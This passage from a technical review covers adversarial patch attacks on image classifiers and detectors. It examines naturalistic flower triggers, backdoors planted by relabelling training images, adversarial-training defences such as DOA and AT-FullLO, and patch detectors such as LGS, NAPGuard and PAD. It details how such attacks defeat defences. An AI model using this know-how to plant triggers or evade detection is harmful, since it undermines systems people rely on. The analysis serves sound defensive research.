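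### Triggers planted through the training data

Other studies use everyday objects as triggers but have to tamper with the training data first. In the title of *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022), "natural" refers to the pictures, and the attacker still has to create the weakness. Photographs of people with guitars or motorcycles often also show jeans, so an attacker who wants jeans as a trigger can find the necessary pictures in a public collection and only has to change their labels.

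To find such objects, Wenger and colleagues built a graph linking the objects in a collection, with each link weighted by the number of pictures that show both objects. A good trigger has strong links to many classes that rarely appear together. In the collection Open Images, this method picked out wheels, jeans and chairs. The researchers then trained classifiers on about ten classes at a time, with false labels on a fifth of the pictures. The trigger object produced the attacker's label in 68% of cases, and clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% without the false labels. In networks trained on correct labels, the same objects produced the attacker's label in 0% of cases, so their presence in the training data alone did not make them triggers for a label the attacker chose.

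In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted Trojans in an ImageNet classifier by relabelling about one photograph in 1,500. For example, they relabelled photographs that already contained a fork as "cicada" and those that contained a doughnut as "spoonbill". The four triggers of this kind worked 31% to 43% of the time. When they instead pasted the same picture of a smiley face or a clownfish into one photograph in 3,000, the triggers worked 96% and 93% of the time, respectively. A pasted picture is probably easier to learn because it hardly changes, whereas forks look different from one photograph to the next. A TnT has the same advantage because the attacker uses the same flower every time.

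An attacker can also plant a trigger without false labels. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats on ImageNet training pictures of cats and kept the label "cat". After training on these pictures, the network was more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else.

Tampering with a network may let people other than the original attacker exploit it. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, looked for new triggers in Trojaned networks without knowing the original ones. They added random noise to the classifier's input images and removed it with a second network, which makes the classifier's adversarial examples easier for people to interpret. A person then picked out suspicious colours or regions in these examples and used them as patches. The patches worked at least as well as the original trigger, but the same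 procedure did not break clean networks. The TnT search does break clean networks, so this procedure probably failed on them because their weaknesses are harder to find.

### Telling a planted trigger from a natural feature

Khaddaj and colleagues use the hats and the tennis ball in a general argument about Trojans. Many defences treat the attacker's training pictures as outliers that a statistical test can find. In classical statistics, such tests work because the statistician knows something about the clean data, for example that it follows a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. If a collection contains many cats in hats, an attacker may have put them there, or people may like to photograph cats in hats. The pictures and labels could be identical in both cases, so a test that uses only the pictures and labels cannot be right in both. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude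 that a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature unless the defender makes assumptions about the data or the attack.

They find such an assumption behind every type of defence they examine, along with a way for it to fail:

- Some defences assume that the attacker's pictures form a separate group inside the network. An attacker who knows this can make them blend in.
- Others assume that the trigger is small or has some other known form, which a hat need not have.
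- A third type assumes that the attacker's pictures do not help the network with honest ones. Correctly labelled pictures with a trigger can help.
- Defences with a mathematical guarantee assume that every important feature appears in more honest pictures than the attacker can plant. In real collections, many important features are rare.

Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. For any feature, let g(k) be the network's average score for the assigned label on pictures with that feature, when exactly k such pictures were in the training set. The strength of the feature is

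s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the gain from one more example. If some other feature were stronger than the planted one, it would make a better trigger itself, and a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first. Khaddaj and colleagues tested this with eight attacks on CIFAR-10. For each attack, they trained 100,000 networks on random parts of the data to estimate how much each picture contributed. They then removed the most suspicious 10% of the pictures (20% in one case) and trained again. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger had been between 11% and 76%, and rose to between 83% and 85%.

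This defence has nothing to remove in a TnT attack, since no training picture contains the flower. The definition doesn't fit a TnT either. g(0) is low for a Trojan, because a network trained without the trigger hasn't learned to link it to the attacker's label, but it is already high for a TnT. Khaddaj and colleagues remark in passing that they would regard such a network as already compromised, which fairly describes the networks that Doan and colleagues attacked.

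The need for an assumption does carry over. Nothing in a single image shows whether an object is a legitimate reason for the network's answer or a trigger, so a defender has to decide which objects may determine the answer and how strongly. However, the argument is about finding planted pictures in a training set and doesn't show that defence is impossible once the network is in use. A defender can then experiment, for instance by moving a suspicious object into other scenes to see whether the network still gives the same answer.

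### What the correct answer is

The attacker's label may not always be wrong for the plant-like ImageNet targets (artichoke, pineapple and custard apple). An artichoke is an unopened flower bud, and a generated flower with thick, overlapping petals could look much like one. If a picture shows a dog and something like an artichoke, "artichoke" is wrong according to ImageNet's single label, but it may reasonably describe part of the picture.

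Casper and colleagues faced this problem in their 2021 experiments with a patch meant to produce "pufferfish", which looked like a crane but had some of a pufferfish's colouring. They concede that a patch is "arguably not adversarial" to the extent that it resembles its target. They also point out that people recognise a resemblance more easily once they know the target, which applies to anyone who looks at a TnT captioned "pineapple". Doan and colleagues asked people in their surveys whether the patches looked natural, not what they showed, so the surveys don't settle whether the patches resemble their targets.

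The network may be making two separate mistakes. It calls a flower an artichoke, and it lets a minor object outweigh the main one. Resemblance could explain only the first. Even real pictures of the target class seldom change the network's answer when added to a scene. When Casper and colleagues pasted them into photographs in 2021, the network's average confidence in the target was only 0.24%, compared with the 0.1% that each of 1,000 classes would get by chance. In the 2022 experiments, the researchers cut patches from the centre of pictures of the target class and screened them as strictly as their other candidates. Only 10.4% worked at least half the time, even though the two classes were easy to confuse. Since real pictures of the target so rarely work, a slight resemblance to it can't explain a success rate of 94%.

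This comparison is indirect, because TnTs are larger than the patches from 2021, and a larger artichoke might determine the network's answer more often. A direct test would be to paste photographs of real artichokes in the same corner and at the same size as the TnTs, but the TnT paper does not include one.

This objection applies less to the other targets. A conch has little in common with a flower beyond its curves and colours, and a car has even less. However, the flower produced the answer "car" on CIFAR-10, whose images are so small that it is hard to judge what anything resembles.

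The clearest evidence comes from face recognition, where the network must name the person in the picture and a flower is not a possible answer. The flower sat in the corner and left the face largely visible, so the correct answer stayed the same. Yet five different flowers made the network answer "Barack Obama" in the great majority of cases. The traffic-sign results also support this, since a flower is not a sign, although any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker there.

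The face results also have limits. All five flowers were tested with the same target, Obama, so they don't show whether an attacker could choose anyone on the network's list. The network also has to pick a name from that list, since it has no label for a stranger or a flower. It is unclear which feature of the flowers leads to the answer. It could be a combination of colours and edges that was common in the training photographs of Obama, but that is a guess.

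A defence may also reduce accuracy on ordinary images if the trigger resembles one of the classes. A network that learns to ignore artichoke-like flowers may become worse at recognising artichokes, whereas a face-recognition network can ignore all flowers and still recognise people just as well. Faces and traffic signs are therefore a cleaner test of a defence than ImageNet, because any answer based on the flower is an error.

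## Training the network on attacked images

Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacked images with their correct labels, so that it learns to classify such images correctly. It has a better record than most defences, many of which failed against stronger attacks soon after publication. But when Doan and colleagues tested TnTs on two networks trained to resist patches, the TnTs defeated both.

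### The attack inside the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights w that make the loss small on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could produce. For patches, this means solving

min over w of E[ max over m, δ of L( f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ; w), y ) ].

Here f is the network, x a training picture and y its correct label. The mask m and the content δ describe the patch, as in the stamping equation for TnTs. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum the defender's. In practice, every training step has three parts:

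1. Take a batch of pictures and attack the network as it currently is.
2. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, using the correct labels.
3. Adjust the weights to lower this loss, then attack the new network in the next step.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, because a colour patch of 11 by 11 pixels has 363 values to choose and the loss depends on them in a complicated way. Training therefore uses an approximate attack, usually projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps along the gradient and moves any value that leaves the permitted range back into it.

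What the network learns depends on how good this approximation is. Suppose three patches on a photograph of a dog would produce losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 2.3. If the attack finds the third patch, training changes the weights to make that patch less harmful. If it finds only the first two, the weights hardly change, and the third patch still works after training.

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, show how narrow this protection can be. They trained a network on German traffic signs with optimised patches in one fixed place. It misclassified only 3.0% of the signs when the test patch was in that place, but 85.6% when the patch could be elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, they also trained a network with patches of random colours instead of optimised ones. Optimised patches then fooled it on 99.9% of the pictures, so training on partly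 covered pictures alone gave almost no protection.

### Two defences against patches

The first defence in the TnT test is Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA), from Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik's *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019). They had found that adversarial training on faint changes to images gave little protection against objects in the scene. When they digitally added eyeglass frames with an optimised pattern to photographs of faces, the best network trained this way identified fewer than 40% of the faces under strong attacks, and fewer than 70% even in unaltered photographs. Such networks coped much better with faint changes, which suggests that they did poorly against the eyeglass frames because they had been trained on a different kind of attack.

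DOA instead trains on images with an adversarial rectangle added. Its inner attack slides a plain grey rectangle across the image to find the position that raises the loss most. It then fills the rectangle at that position with a pattern optimised by up to 50 steps of projected gradient descent. The attack is untargeted, since the defender does not know which label a future attacker will want. A faster version uses the gradient to pick a short list of positions and tries the grey rectangle only at those.

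This worked well on the attacks that Wu and colleagues tried. Under the strongest version of a digital sticker attack on stop signs, a DOA network recognised 90.5% of the signs, compared with 25% for an undefended one. For a face-recognition task with ten people, they trained with rectangles covering about 10% of the picture and tested with noisy patches. When the patches were the same size as the rectangles, four versions of DOA classified 96% to 98% of the faces correctly, while the undefended network classified 41%. The DOA versions' accuracy fell to between 57% and 92% with patches covering 20% of the picture, and to between 24% and 44% at 25%. Robustness at 20% therefore depends on the version, although Wu and colleagues describe DOA as highly robust up to that size.

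Rao and colleagues developed the second defence, adversarial training with full location optimisation (AT-FullLO). DOA uses a grey rectangle to choose the patch's position before working out its pattern, so the position may not suit the final pattern. AT-FullLO adjusts both together. It starts with random colours at a random position, and each step changes the colours along the gradient. It then tries moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and makes the move that raises the loss most, if any does. The patch must stay out of the central 10 by 10 pixels so that the main object remains visible. Half of each training batch consists of unattacked pictures.

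Against 8-by-8-pixel patches on CIFAR-10, the AT-FullLO network misclassified 45.1% of pictures, compared with 100% for the undefended network. On traffic signs, AT-FullLO reduced the error rate from 98.8% to 10.6%. In these tests, the attacker had 33 attempts at each picture and up to 1,000 steps per attempt. With only three attempts of 50 steps, the AT-FullLO network's error rate on CIFAR-10 was 24.4%. A weak attack can therefore make an adversarially trained network look much more robust than it is.

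Both defences train on patches fitted to one picture at a time, whereas TnTs have to work on almost any picture. That difference alone should not matter much, because a patch made for one picture is usually the stronger attack on it. Rao and colleagues tested this with universal noisy patches aimed at one class. An undefended network misclassified 74.8% of pictures with these patches, while the AT-FullLO network misclassified 9.1%, up from 8.8% without an attack.

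### TnTs against the trained networks

For their test on CIFAR-10, Doan and colleagues used a DOA network that Wu and colleagues had published and trained an AT-FullLO network themselves. Both had trained on patches of 11 by 11 pixels, about 12% of a 32-by-32 picture, and the TnTs were the same size. The attacker wanted every picture to get the label "car". The table gives the percentage of pictures that each network classified correctly:

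| Attack | DOA | AT-FullLO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 90.44% |
| Noisy patches, any error | 80.43% | 72.2% |
| LaVAN, target "car" | 84.64% | 78.44% |
| TnT, target "car" | 13.78% | 11.02% |

The researchers also tried larger TnTs, covering about 20% of the picture, because DOA is claimed to work up to that size. Robust accuracy fell to 5.6%.

The attacks in the table had different goals. The noisy patches, which Doan and colleagues made with code from the two defence papers, only had to cause an error, while the LaVAN patches and the TnTs had to make the network classify the image as "car". Doan and colleagues suggest that the LaVAN patches did less damage because a targeted attack is harder. The TnTs were also targeted but did far more damage, so the difference in goals cannot explain their success. LaVAN is therefore the fairer comparison for the TnTs, and it lowered the DOA network's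 accuracy by less than two percentage points.

It is unclear whether the test included pictures of cars, the target class, but the defences failed either way. Doan and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of attacked pictures that the network classifies correctly, without saying whether they left out the target class, as Wu and colleagues did in their own patch tests. A car labelled "car" counts as correct even when the attack works perfectly, and cars make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, so a perfect attack on the full set would leave robust accuracy at 10%. If the test included cars and the networks classified them all correctly, the DOA network classified only about 4% of the other pictures correctly and the AT-FullLO network about 1%. The 5.6% robust accuracy against larger TnTs suggests that the researchers left cars out, at least in that test, since a trigger for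 "car" would be unlikely to make a network miss nearly half of the real cars.

It is less certain how far this failure extends, because the test covers only two networks, one target class and pictures so small that the flower is 11 pixels wide. Doan and colleagues did not attack the face-recognition version of DOA, which had done best against noisy patches and for which a flower is never a correct answer. Larger pictures might help a network tell a flower from the object it should classify, or they might give the attacker more detail to exploit.

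### Why the training missed them

Doan and colleagues hypothesize that, because a TnT has to look natural, the search for one must exploit weaknesses in how the network responds to natural features, and that training on noisy patches does not correct those weaknesses. They compare this to Wu and colleagues' finding that training on faint changes does not protect against patches.

The comparison is not quite right, though. Faint changes to a whole picture and large changes to one region are different sets of attacks, and neither contains the other. But a flower of 11 by 11 pixels is one of the patches that AT-FullLO's inner attack could have chosen, because it may give the pixels in the square any colours at all. In symbols, if N is the set of natural patches and P the set of all patches of the same size, then

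max over N of L ≤ max over P of L.

An attacker whose patch doesn't need to look natural can still use the TnT. The AT-FullLO network's robust accuracy against arbitrary patches of this size is therefore at most 11.02%, even though it was 72.2% against the noisy patches in the test. The training failed because its inner attack did not find the most damaging patches, and the noisy attacks in the test did not find them either.

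Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, provide evidence that the starting point of the search matters. They trained classifiers on Tiny-ImageNet and attacked them with universal patches covering about 14% of the picture. Some attacks began with random noise, some with a crop from a real picture and some with a smooth, low-frequency pattern. The table shows the percentage of pictures classified correctly under each attack:

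| Training method | No attack | Start from noise | Start from a real picture | Start from a smooth pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55% | 3% | 3% | 7% |
| Universal adversarial training, an earlier method | 49% | 41% | 9% | 15% |
| Meta adversarial training, patches started from noise | 58% | 56% | 32% | 26% |
| Meta adversarial training, patches started from real pictures | 59% | 56% | 55% | 53% |

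The earlier method looked fairly robust until the attacker began with a piece of a real picture. Even with the better method, a network trained only on patches started from noise lost more than 20 points when the starting point changed. Gradient steps make local improvements, so a search that starts from noise tends to find weaknesses near noise. TnTs come from a different part of the space of patches, and the DOA and AT-FullLO networks may never have trained on anything like them. These results support the general idea behind the hypothesis, but they do not show that the natural look itself matters, because the patches that started from real pictures did not have to stay natural.

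Another possible explanation is gradient masking, in which training makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the weakness. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found this in networks trained to recognise handwritten digits under three kinds of noise. The networks seemed to withstand attacks that followed the gradient, but adding attacks that did not use it cut their accuracy to 52%. A TnT search uses the gradient, but passes it back through the generator to 128 input numbers and restarts from many random flowers. It might therefore get past an obstacle that stops a search over individual pixels.

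An experiment could separate these explanations by attacking the same trained network several times and changing only how the attacker searches. The target, patch size, position, number of steps and number of restarts would stay the same. One attacker would adjust pixels starting from noise, a second would adjust pixels starting from ordinary flowers, a third would run the TnT search, and a fourth would search the inputs of a generator that draws unnatural patterns. If only the TnT search succeeded, the natural features would probably be the cause. If the generator of unnatural patterns did equally well, the cause would be the search method. If adjusting the pixels of ordinary flowers were enough, the cause would be the starting point. Doan and colleagues could already have run part of this experiment with the variant that changes the generator's weights and produces noisy patches, but their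 results for the two defences do not include it.

### Training on TnTs themselves

The obvious next step is to use TnTs as the inner attack. The generator G would stay fixed, and the training would solve

min over w of E[ max over z of L( f(A(x, G(z)); w), y ) ],

where A stamps the generated flower on the picture. Doan and colleagues mention training on TnTs as a possible remedy but did not try it. They argue that it would not give a general defence, because a network trained on flower TnTs might still fall to TnTs made from other objects. The argument has three premises, and the evidence for them differs.

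The first is that training on flower TnTs would protect against flower TnTs. Doan and colleagues say only that it might. A fixed collection of TnTs would probably not be enough, because the network could learn those particular flowers while a new search found others. Meta adversarial training shows one way round this problem. Metzen and colleagues keep 1,000 patches, each with its own target class, and go on improving them throughout the training. At each step the software picks five patches at random for a picture, takes the one with the highest loss and refines it with five gradient steps. It then trains the network on the refined patch ξ and moves the stored patch Ξ a quarter of the way towards it:

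Ξ ← 0.75 · Ξ + 0.25 · ξ.

If a stored pixel has a brightness of 0.40 and its refined version has 0.60, the new stored value is 0.45. Updating the patches this way lets them keep up with the changing network and avoids computing a universal patch from scratch at every training step. The same procedure could store latent vectors for flowers.

*Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (Li and Ji, 2021) trains a generator to act as the attacker. For each picture, the generator produces both a pattern and a position in a single pass, 40 to 50 times faster than attacks that optimise each patch separately. Training alternates between the classifier, which learns to lower the loss, and the generator, which learns to raise it. Li and Ji report that the resulting classifiers resist patches better than DOA networks do. But the generator can produce noise, so the method would need a further constraint to keep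 the patches natural. These results make the first premise plausible for flowers, although nobody has tested it on TnTs.

The second premise is that the attacker can use other objects. This is plausible because attacks on object detectors have already used dogs and cars. For classifiers, however, Doan and colleagues tried only flowers, and some objects may have fewer colours and shapes that the search can use. The defender could also train on hundreds of kinds of object. The attacker would then need an object unlike all of them that still worked as a trigger.

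The argument therefore depends on the third premise, that protection against some objects does not carry over to others. This is uncertain even for two objects. A network trained on flowers might learn to ignore particular petals and remain vulnerable to feathers. Or it might learn a more general rule, such as not letting a small object in the corner outweigh the main one, which would help against any object. Training on flowers alone does not particularly favor the general rule. Only testing the network on objects left out of training would show which it had learned.

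### Robustness to several attacks at once

The closest evidence comes from studies of other attacks. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against faint noise, which may change every pixel slightly, and against small rotations and shifts. A network trained on the noise classified 71.0% of the pictures correctly under that attack, but its accuracy fell to 8.7% when the attacker could choose the worse of the two attacks for each picture. A network trained only on rotations and shifts got 0% right under the noise. Some protection did carry over between two kinds of noise. A network trained on noise with a limit on the total change got 53.4% right against noise with a limit on the change to each pixel, compared with 0% for an undefended network.

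They also prove that two kinds of robustness can exclude each other. In their simplified task, the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals y, and many weak features are each very slightly correlated with y. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with an average of 0.02 · y and random variation of standard deviation 1. Their sum then averages 200 · y with a standard deviation of 100, so it predicts the label well. An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.04 can change the sum's average from 200 to −200, but can barely move the strong feature. Another attacker, who may change the features by a total of 2, can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can move the sum by only 2. A network must rely on the strong feature to withstand the first attacker and on the weak ones to withstand the second. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks,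 is at least 50%, so none does better than always giving the same answer.

This result does not directly apply to flowers and other objects. The two attackers in the proof have different powers, and each can destroy exactly the feature that the other leaves intact. An attacker with a flower and an attacker with a feather have the same power, since each can replace one region of the picture. A network that relied on the rest of the scene could withstand both. The proof therefore gives no reason to think that a defence against all objects is impossible, and the experiments show only that we should not assume protection extends from one attack to another.

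Training on several attacks together helps. Tramèr and Boneh tried training on every attack for each picture and training on only the worst one. With the second method, accuracy under the worse of noise and rotation rose from 8.7% to 65.7%, about five points below the best accuracy estimated from separate networks. But when the attacker combined a weaker rotation with weaker noise, accuracy fell to 56.0%. An attacker with natural objects could likewise put two in one scene, or design an object that falls between the kinds used in training.

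A defender might instead wait for new triggers to appear and then update the network. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, study this approach. They found that adversarial training generalises poorly to new attacks, and that further training on a new attack can weaken the network against old ones. Their remedy is an extra penalty, which grows with the distance an attack can move the network's logits, the scores it turns into probabilities. They justify it with a bound on the difference between the losses under two attacks:

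L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · (d₁ + d₂) + D.

d₁ and d₂ are the largest distances that the two attacks can move the logits, averaged over the pictures. M is an upper limit on how quickly the loss changes with the logits, and D allows for the limited number of pictures. In experiments with three sequential attacks, the penalty raised accuracy under the worst of them by 5.48 percentage points. Across 12 types of attack and more than 100 combinations, it generally helped against both new and old attacks.

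If the bound is applied to TnTs, with flowers in attack 2 and an object the defender has never seen in attack 1, training with the penalty lowers d₂ directly. It lowers d₁ only if the network also happens to respond less to the new object, which is uncertain. Even if the defender later updates the network, the first attacker to use a new object succeeds for a time. Dai and colleagues define the task to allow for this, tolerating a higher loss for a limited time after a new attack appears.

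Other recent work gives little reason to expect protection to extend to attacks absent from training. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) still describes most defences as tied to one predefined threat and much weaker outside it. *Generalist++* (2025) reports that its networks handle kinds of image damage absent from training, such as blur, better than other adversarially trained networks do. But an attacker looks for the network's remaining weaknesses, and blur does not test for that. *IPG* (2025), which trains object detectors on patches, comes closer to the right test. It reports separate results for patches used in training and for new ones made against the trained detector, a distinction that *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) also draws for programs that detect patches. Even so, testing on new patches from the same method does not show whether protection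 extends to new kinds of object.

### Cost in accuracy and computation

Adversarial training on faint changes usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary pictures. Training on patches often avoids this. Rao and colleagues found an error rate of 8.8% on unattacked CIFAR-10 pictures with AT-FullLO, compared with 9.7% with ordinary training. They found no difference on traffic signs. Meta adversarial training raised clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet by four points. DOA did not reduce clean accuracy on faces, but on US traffic signs clean accuracy fell from 98.7% to 92.5% for the version most robust to stickers, and to 95.8% for its faster counterpart.

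Rao and colleagues suspect that learning to resist noisy patches does not interfere with normal recognition because the patches look so unlike ordinary pictures. That explanation may not hold for TnTs, which resemble pictures of real flowers. ImageNet has a "daisy" class, so a network trained on flower TnTs would have to ignore some flowers and still recognise others.

The extra computation is a more certain drawback. AT-FullLO runs the network five times per attack step, rather than once as for a patch in a fixed place, because it tests four moves of the patch. When Rao and colleagues gave each method the same number of runs on CIFAR-10, putting the patches in random places worked better, with an error rate of 35.7% under the attack that optimises position, compared with 56.5% for AT-FullLO. Meta adversarial training needs about as much computation as ordinary adversarial training, but with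 TnTs, each step of the search would also have to run a generator. In both of Tramèr and Boneh's methods, the computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks. A defender who treated 100 kinds of object as separate attacks would have to run 100 searches for every batch, while an attacker needs only one successful search against the finished network.

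## Finding the trigger by its appearance

A defender can also leave the network unchanged and clean each picture before it reaches the network. Because the cleaning program is separate, it can work with many different networks without retraining them. It has to find the trigger, and the defences in this section look for it in the picture itself. Nearly all the evidence about these defences comes from attacks that hide people from object detectors, whereas a TnT makes a classifier give a wrong label.

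### Detecting and removing a patch

Most of these defences work in the same way:

1. Give each part of the picture a score for how much it looks like an adversarial patch.
2. Compare the scores with a threshold to get a mask m̂, which is 1 where the program suspects a patch and 0 elsewhere.
3. Replace the suspicious pixels with black, with grey or with a guess at what was behind them.
4. Pass the result to the classifier or detector.

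In symbols, the cleaned picture is

x̂ = (1 − m̂) ⊙ x′ + m̂ ⊙ r,

where x′ is the attacked picture and r the replacement. This is the stamping equation for TnTs again, with the defender's filling in place of the flower. If the mask covers the whole flower, the trigger is gone, whatever the attacker optimised it to do. If the mask misses part of the flower, the rest may still work, and if it covers the main object, the network can no longer recognise that object.

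The choice of filling matters little. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared eleven defences on the same attacks. Black filling did somewhat better than grey, and repairing the picture helped some defences and not others. The methods differ mainly in the cue they use to compute the score in step 1.

### Sharp changes, entropy and wavelets

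Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) detects sharp changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. The gradient in its name is this change in brightness, not the gradient of a loss. Brightness along a row of a noisy patch might run 40, 220, 90, 250, with steps of 180, 130 and 160. Along a petal it might run 200, 203, 207, 210, with steps of 3 or 4. LGS measures these steps in small blocks and suppresses the blocks that exceed a threshold.

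LGS can therefore miss a smooth flower and mark gravel, foliage or lettering in the background instead. In *NAPGuard*, a paper on detecting naturalistic patches, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared their own method with LGS. At the recommended threshold of 0.1, LGS marked large parts of the picture unrelated to the patch, so they raised the threshold to 0.17. Even then, on a scale where 100 is perfect, LGS scored only 4.1 for locating the GNAP patches of Hu and colleagues, which a GAN makes to look like dogs and other things, and 3.0 for locating T-SEA, a noisy patch. Because LGS also failed on the noisy patch, the natural look of the GNAP patches doesn't explain its poor results.

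Jedi looks for high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values in a small window are. In its usual form,

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with value i. A window in a single colour has an entropy of 0, and one with 64 equally common values has an entropy of 6. After finding such windows, Jedi uses a neural network to complete the outline of the patch. Entropy ignores the order of the pixels, so a petal that shades gently through 64 values scores as high as noise made of the same 64 values. A shaded flower that LGS would pass could thus alert Jedi. But a harmless flower with the same shading would alert it too.

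A newer method measures detail at several scales. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, call it Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD). It uses the wavelet transform, which splits a picture into a coarser copy and the detail lost in making that copy. For a block of two by two pixels with brightness a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the three kinds of detail are

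- ½ · (b + d − a − c), the difference between right and left;
- ½ · (c + d − a − b), the difference between bottom and top;
- ½ · (a + d − b − c), the difference between the diagonals.

ASD takes the square root of the sum of their squares as the strength of the detail. With brightness running from 0 to 1, a block with 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right has a strength of 0.6, while one with 0.45 and 0.55 has a strength of 0.1. ASD averages these strengths over neighbouring blocks, marks everything above 0.17 and blurs it. It then repeats the procedure on the coarser copy, doubling the threshold each time because the transform also doubles the brightness values. At the third level, it compares areas 4 pixels wide.

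Zhang and colleagues found that two kinds of adversarial pattern had much stronger detail than ordinary parts of photographs at nearly every scale. Neither kind was restricted to particular colours. The researchers did not publish this measurement for naturalistic patches, and a flower with large, evenly coloured petals could have little detail at these scales except along its edges.

They also saw that an attacker could use faint contrasts to stay under the threshold, so they combined ASD with a detector adversarially trained on faint changes. They argue that a pattern with weak wavelet detail must be a small change to the pixels, which the trained detector can withstand. But they prove only the converse, that if no pixel changes by more than ε, the detail at level i changes by at most 2ⁱ · ε. The claim itself is false, because an evenly yellow area has no detail but may differ greatly from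 whatever it covers. Both parts of this defence can therefore miss a smooth natural object.

### Learning from examples of patches

Three of the methods train a neural network to recognise patches. SAC (Segment and Complete) labels each pixel as patch or not. Ad-YOLO adds "patch" to the 80 classes of an ordinary object detector, so it detects a patch the same way it detects a dog or a car. NAPGuard uses a detector with "patch" as its only class.

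A network trained to detect patches learns whatever its training examples have in common, so it can miss a natural object that doesn't resemble them. Ad-YOLO's original examples included no naturalistic patches. If such patches are added, the network must learn to flag a patch that looks like a dog without also flagging real dogs.

The NAPGuard developers start from the idea that a patch does its harm through fine detail, and that the fine detail of a naturalistic patch resembles that of its surroundings. They therefore also train the detector on a sharpened copy of each picture, x − ∇²x. The Laplacian ∇² compares each pixel with its neighbours, and subtracting it exaggerates edges. A row of pixels with values 10, 10, 20, 20 becomes 10, 0, 30, 20. The detector learns by minimising

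(1 − α) · L_d + α · L_a + β · L_p,

with α = 0.4 and β = 10. L_d is the usual detection loss on the original picture and L_a the same loss on the sharpened copy. L_p measures how far the network's internal features differ between the two, so lowering it encourages the network to rely on features that survive sharpening. When the detector is in use, a further step blurs smooth, natural-looking regions to make the rest stand out.

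The researchers used pictures with five versions of the noisy T-SEA patch and two GNAP dog patches for training, then tested on these and 18 other patches. The sharpened copies raised the score for locating DM-NAP patches, which Lin and colleagues make with a diffusion model, from 54.5 to 98.6. They also raised the score for LAP, a third kind of naturalistic patch, from 36.2 to 86.1. The blurring step raised the average for naturalistic patches only from 90.9 to 91.0, according to the NAPGuard supplement.

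Some of what NAPGuard learned from dog patches carried over to patches resembling other objects. It scored 98.9 for a bulbul (a songbird), 96 to 97 for two peacocks, 86.9 for a flower and 68.2 for a penguin. But the test was rather easy in other respects, because the dog patches in the training set and all these other patches appeared at the same relative size on people in the same collection of 288 street and outdoor photographs, called INRIA. The detector may partly have learned what those scenes look like without a patch, or where on a person's body to look.

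Tests by other groups give reason to suspect this. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that NAPGuard scored 99.5 for locating the paper's patches on INRIA but only 43 to 58 on four collections of pictures taken from cars, where it often drew its box too small or missed the patch. The patches were not made to look natural, and people appear smaller in the driving pictures, so the drop comes from the new scenes and smaller patches. *DynamicPAE* (2024) reports NAPGuard scores of 66 on a GAN-made naturalistic patch and 71 on T-SEA, compared with the 88 and 98 that NAPGuard's developers had measured. A defender who trains on one set of scenes shouldn't count on getting the published accuracy in another.

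### Mismatch with the scene

A patch can look out of place even if it doesn't look like noise. PAD (Patch-Agnostic Defense), which needs no examples of patches, looks for regions whose content has little to do with their surroundings and whose image quality differs from the rest of the image. It then uses Segment Anything, a large pretrained network that outlines objects, to find the exact borders of these regions. Jing et al. (2024) report that PAD improves on earlier defences against several kinds of patch, including naturalistic ones.

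A dog's face on a pedestrian's chest is out of place however realistic it looks, so a natural look alone does not remove this cue. But many harmless things are out of place too. In tests with printed patches, Zheng and colleagues found that PAD tended to mistake people for patches and erase them, and Cao and colleagues saw it mark buildings behind pedestrians. An attacker can also weaken the cue by placing a TnT where it belongs, such as a flower in a vase on a desk. If the flower is printed, the same camera captures it and the rest of the scene, which should reduce any difference in image quality.

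Two defences use generative models to detect what doesn't belong in a picture. NutNet, from *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024), cuts the picture into blocks and passes each through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it. The autoencoder is trained to restore blocks from clean pictures well and anything else badly. NutNet greys out the blocks that are badly distorted after restoration. DIFFender uses a diffusion model with two text prompts, one to locate the patch and one to repair the picture.

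A natural object should be hard for both NutNet and DIFFender, because a model that has learned what ordinary photographs look like has also learned what flowers look like. If the model restores the TnT faithfully, there is no difference for the defence to detect. If the designers make the model restore less, it will also distort more harmless objects. Both defences lower detection performance on pictures without patches. In the supplement to the benchmark, the AP for people, averaged across eleven detectors, was 92.7 without a defence, 89.4 with NutNet and 86.6 with DIFFender. SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard left it practically unchanged, and PAD lowered it to 91.4.

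### How the defences fared against artificial dogs

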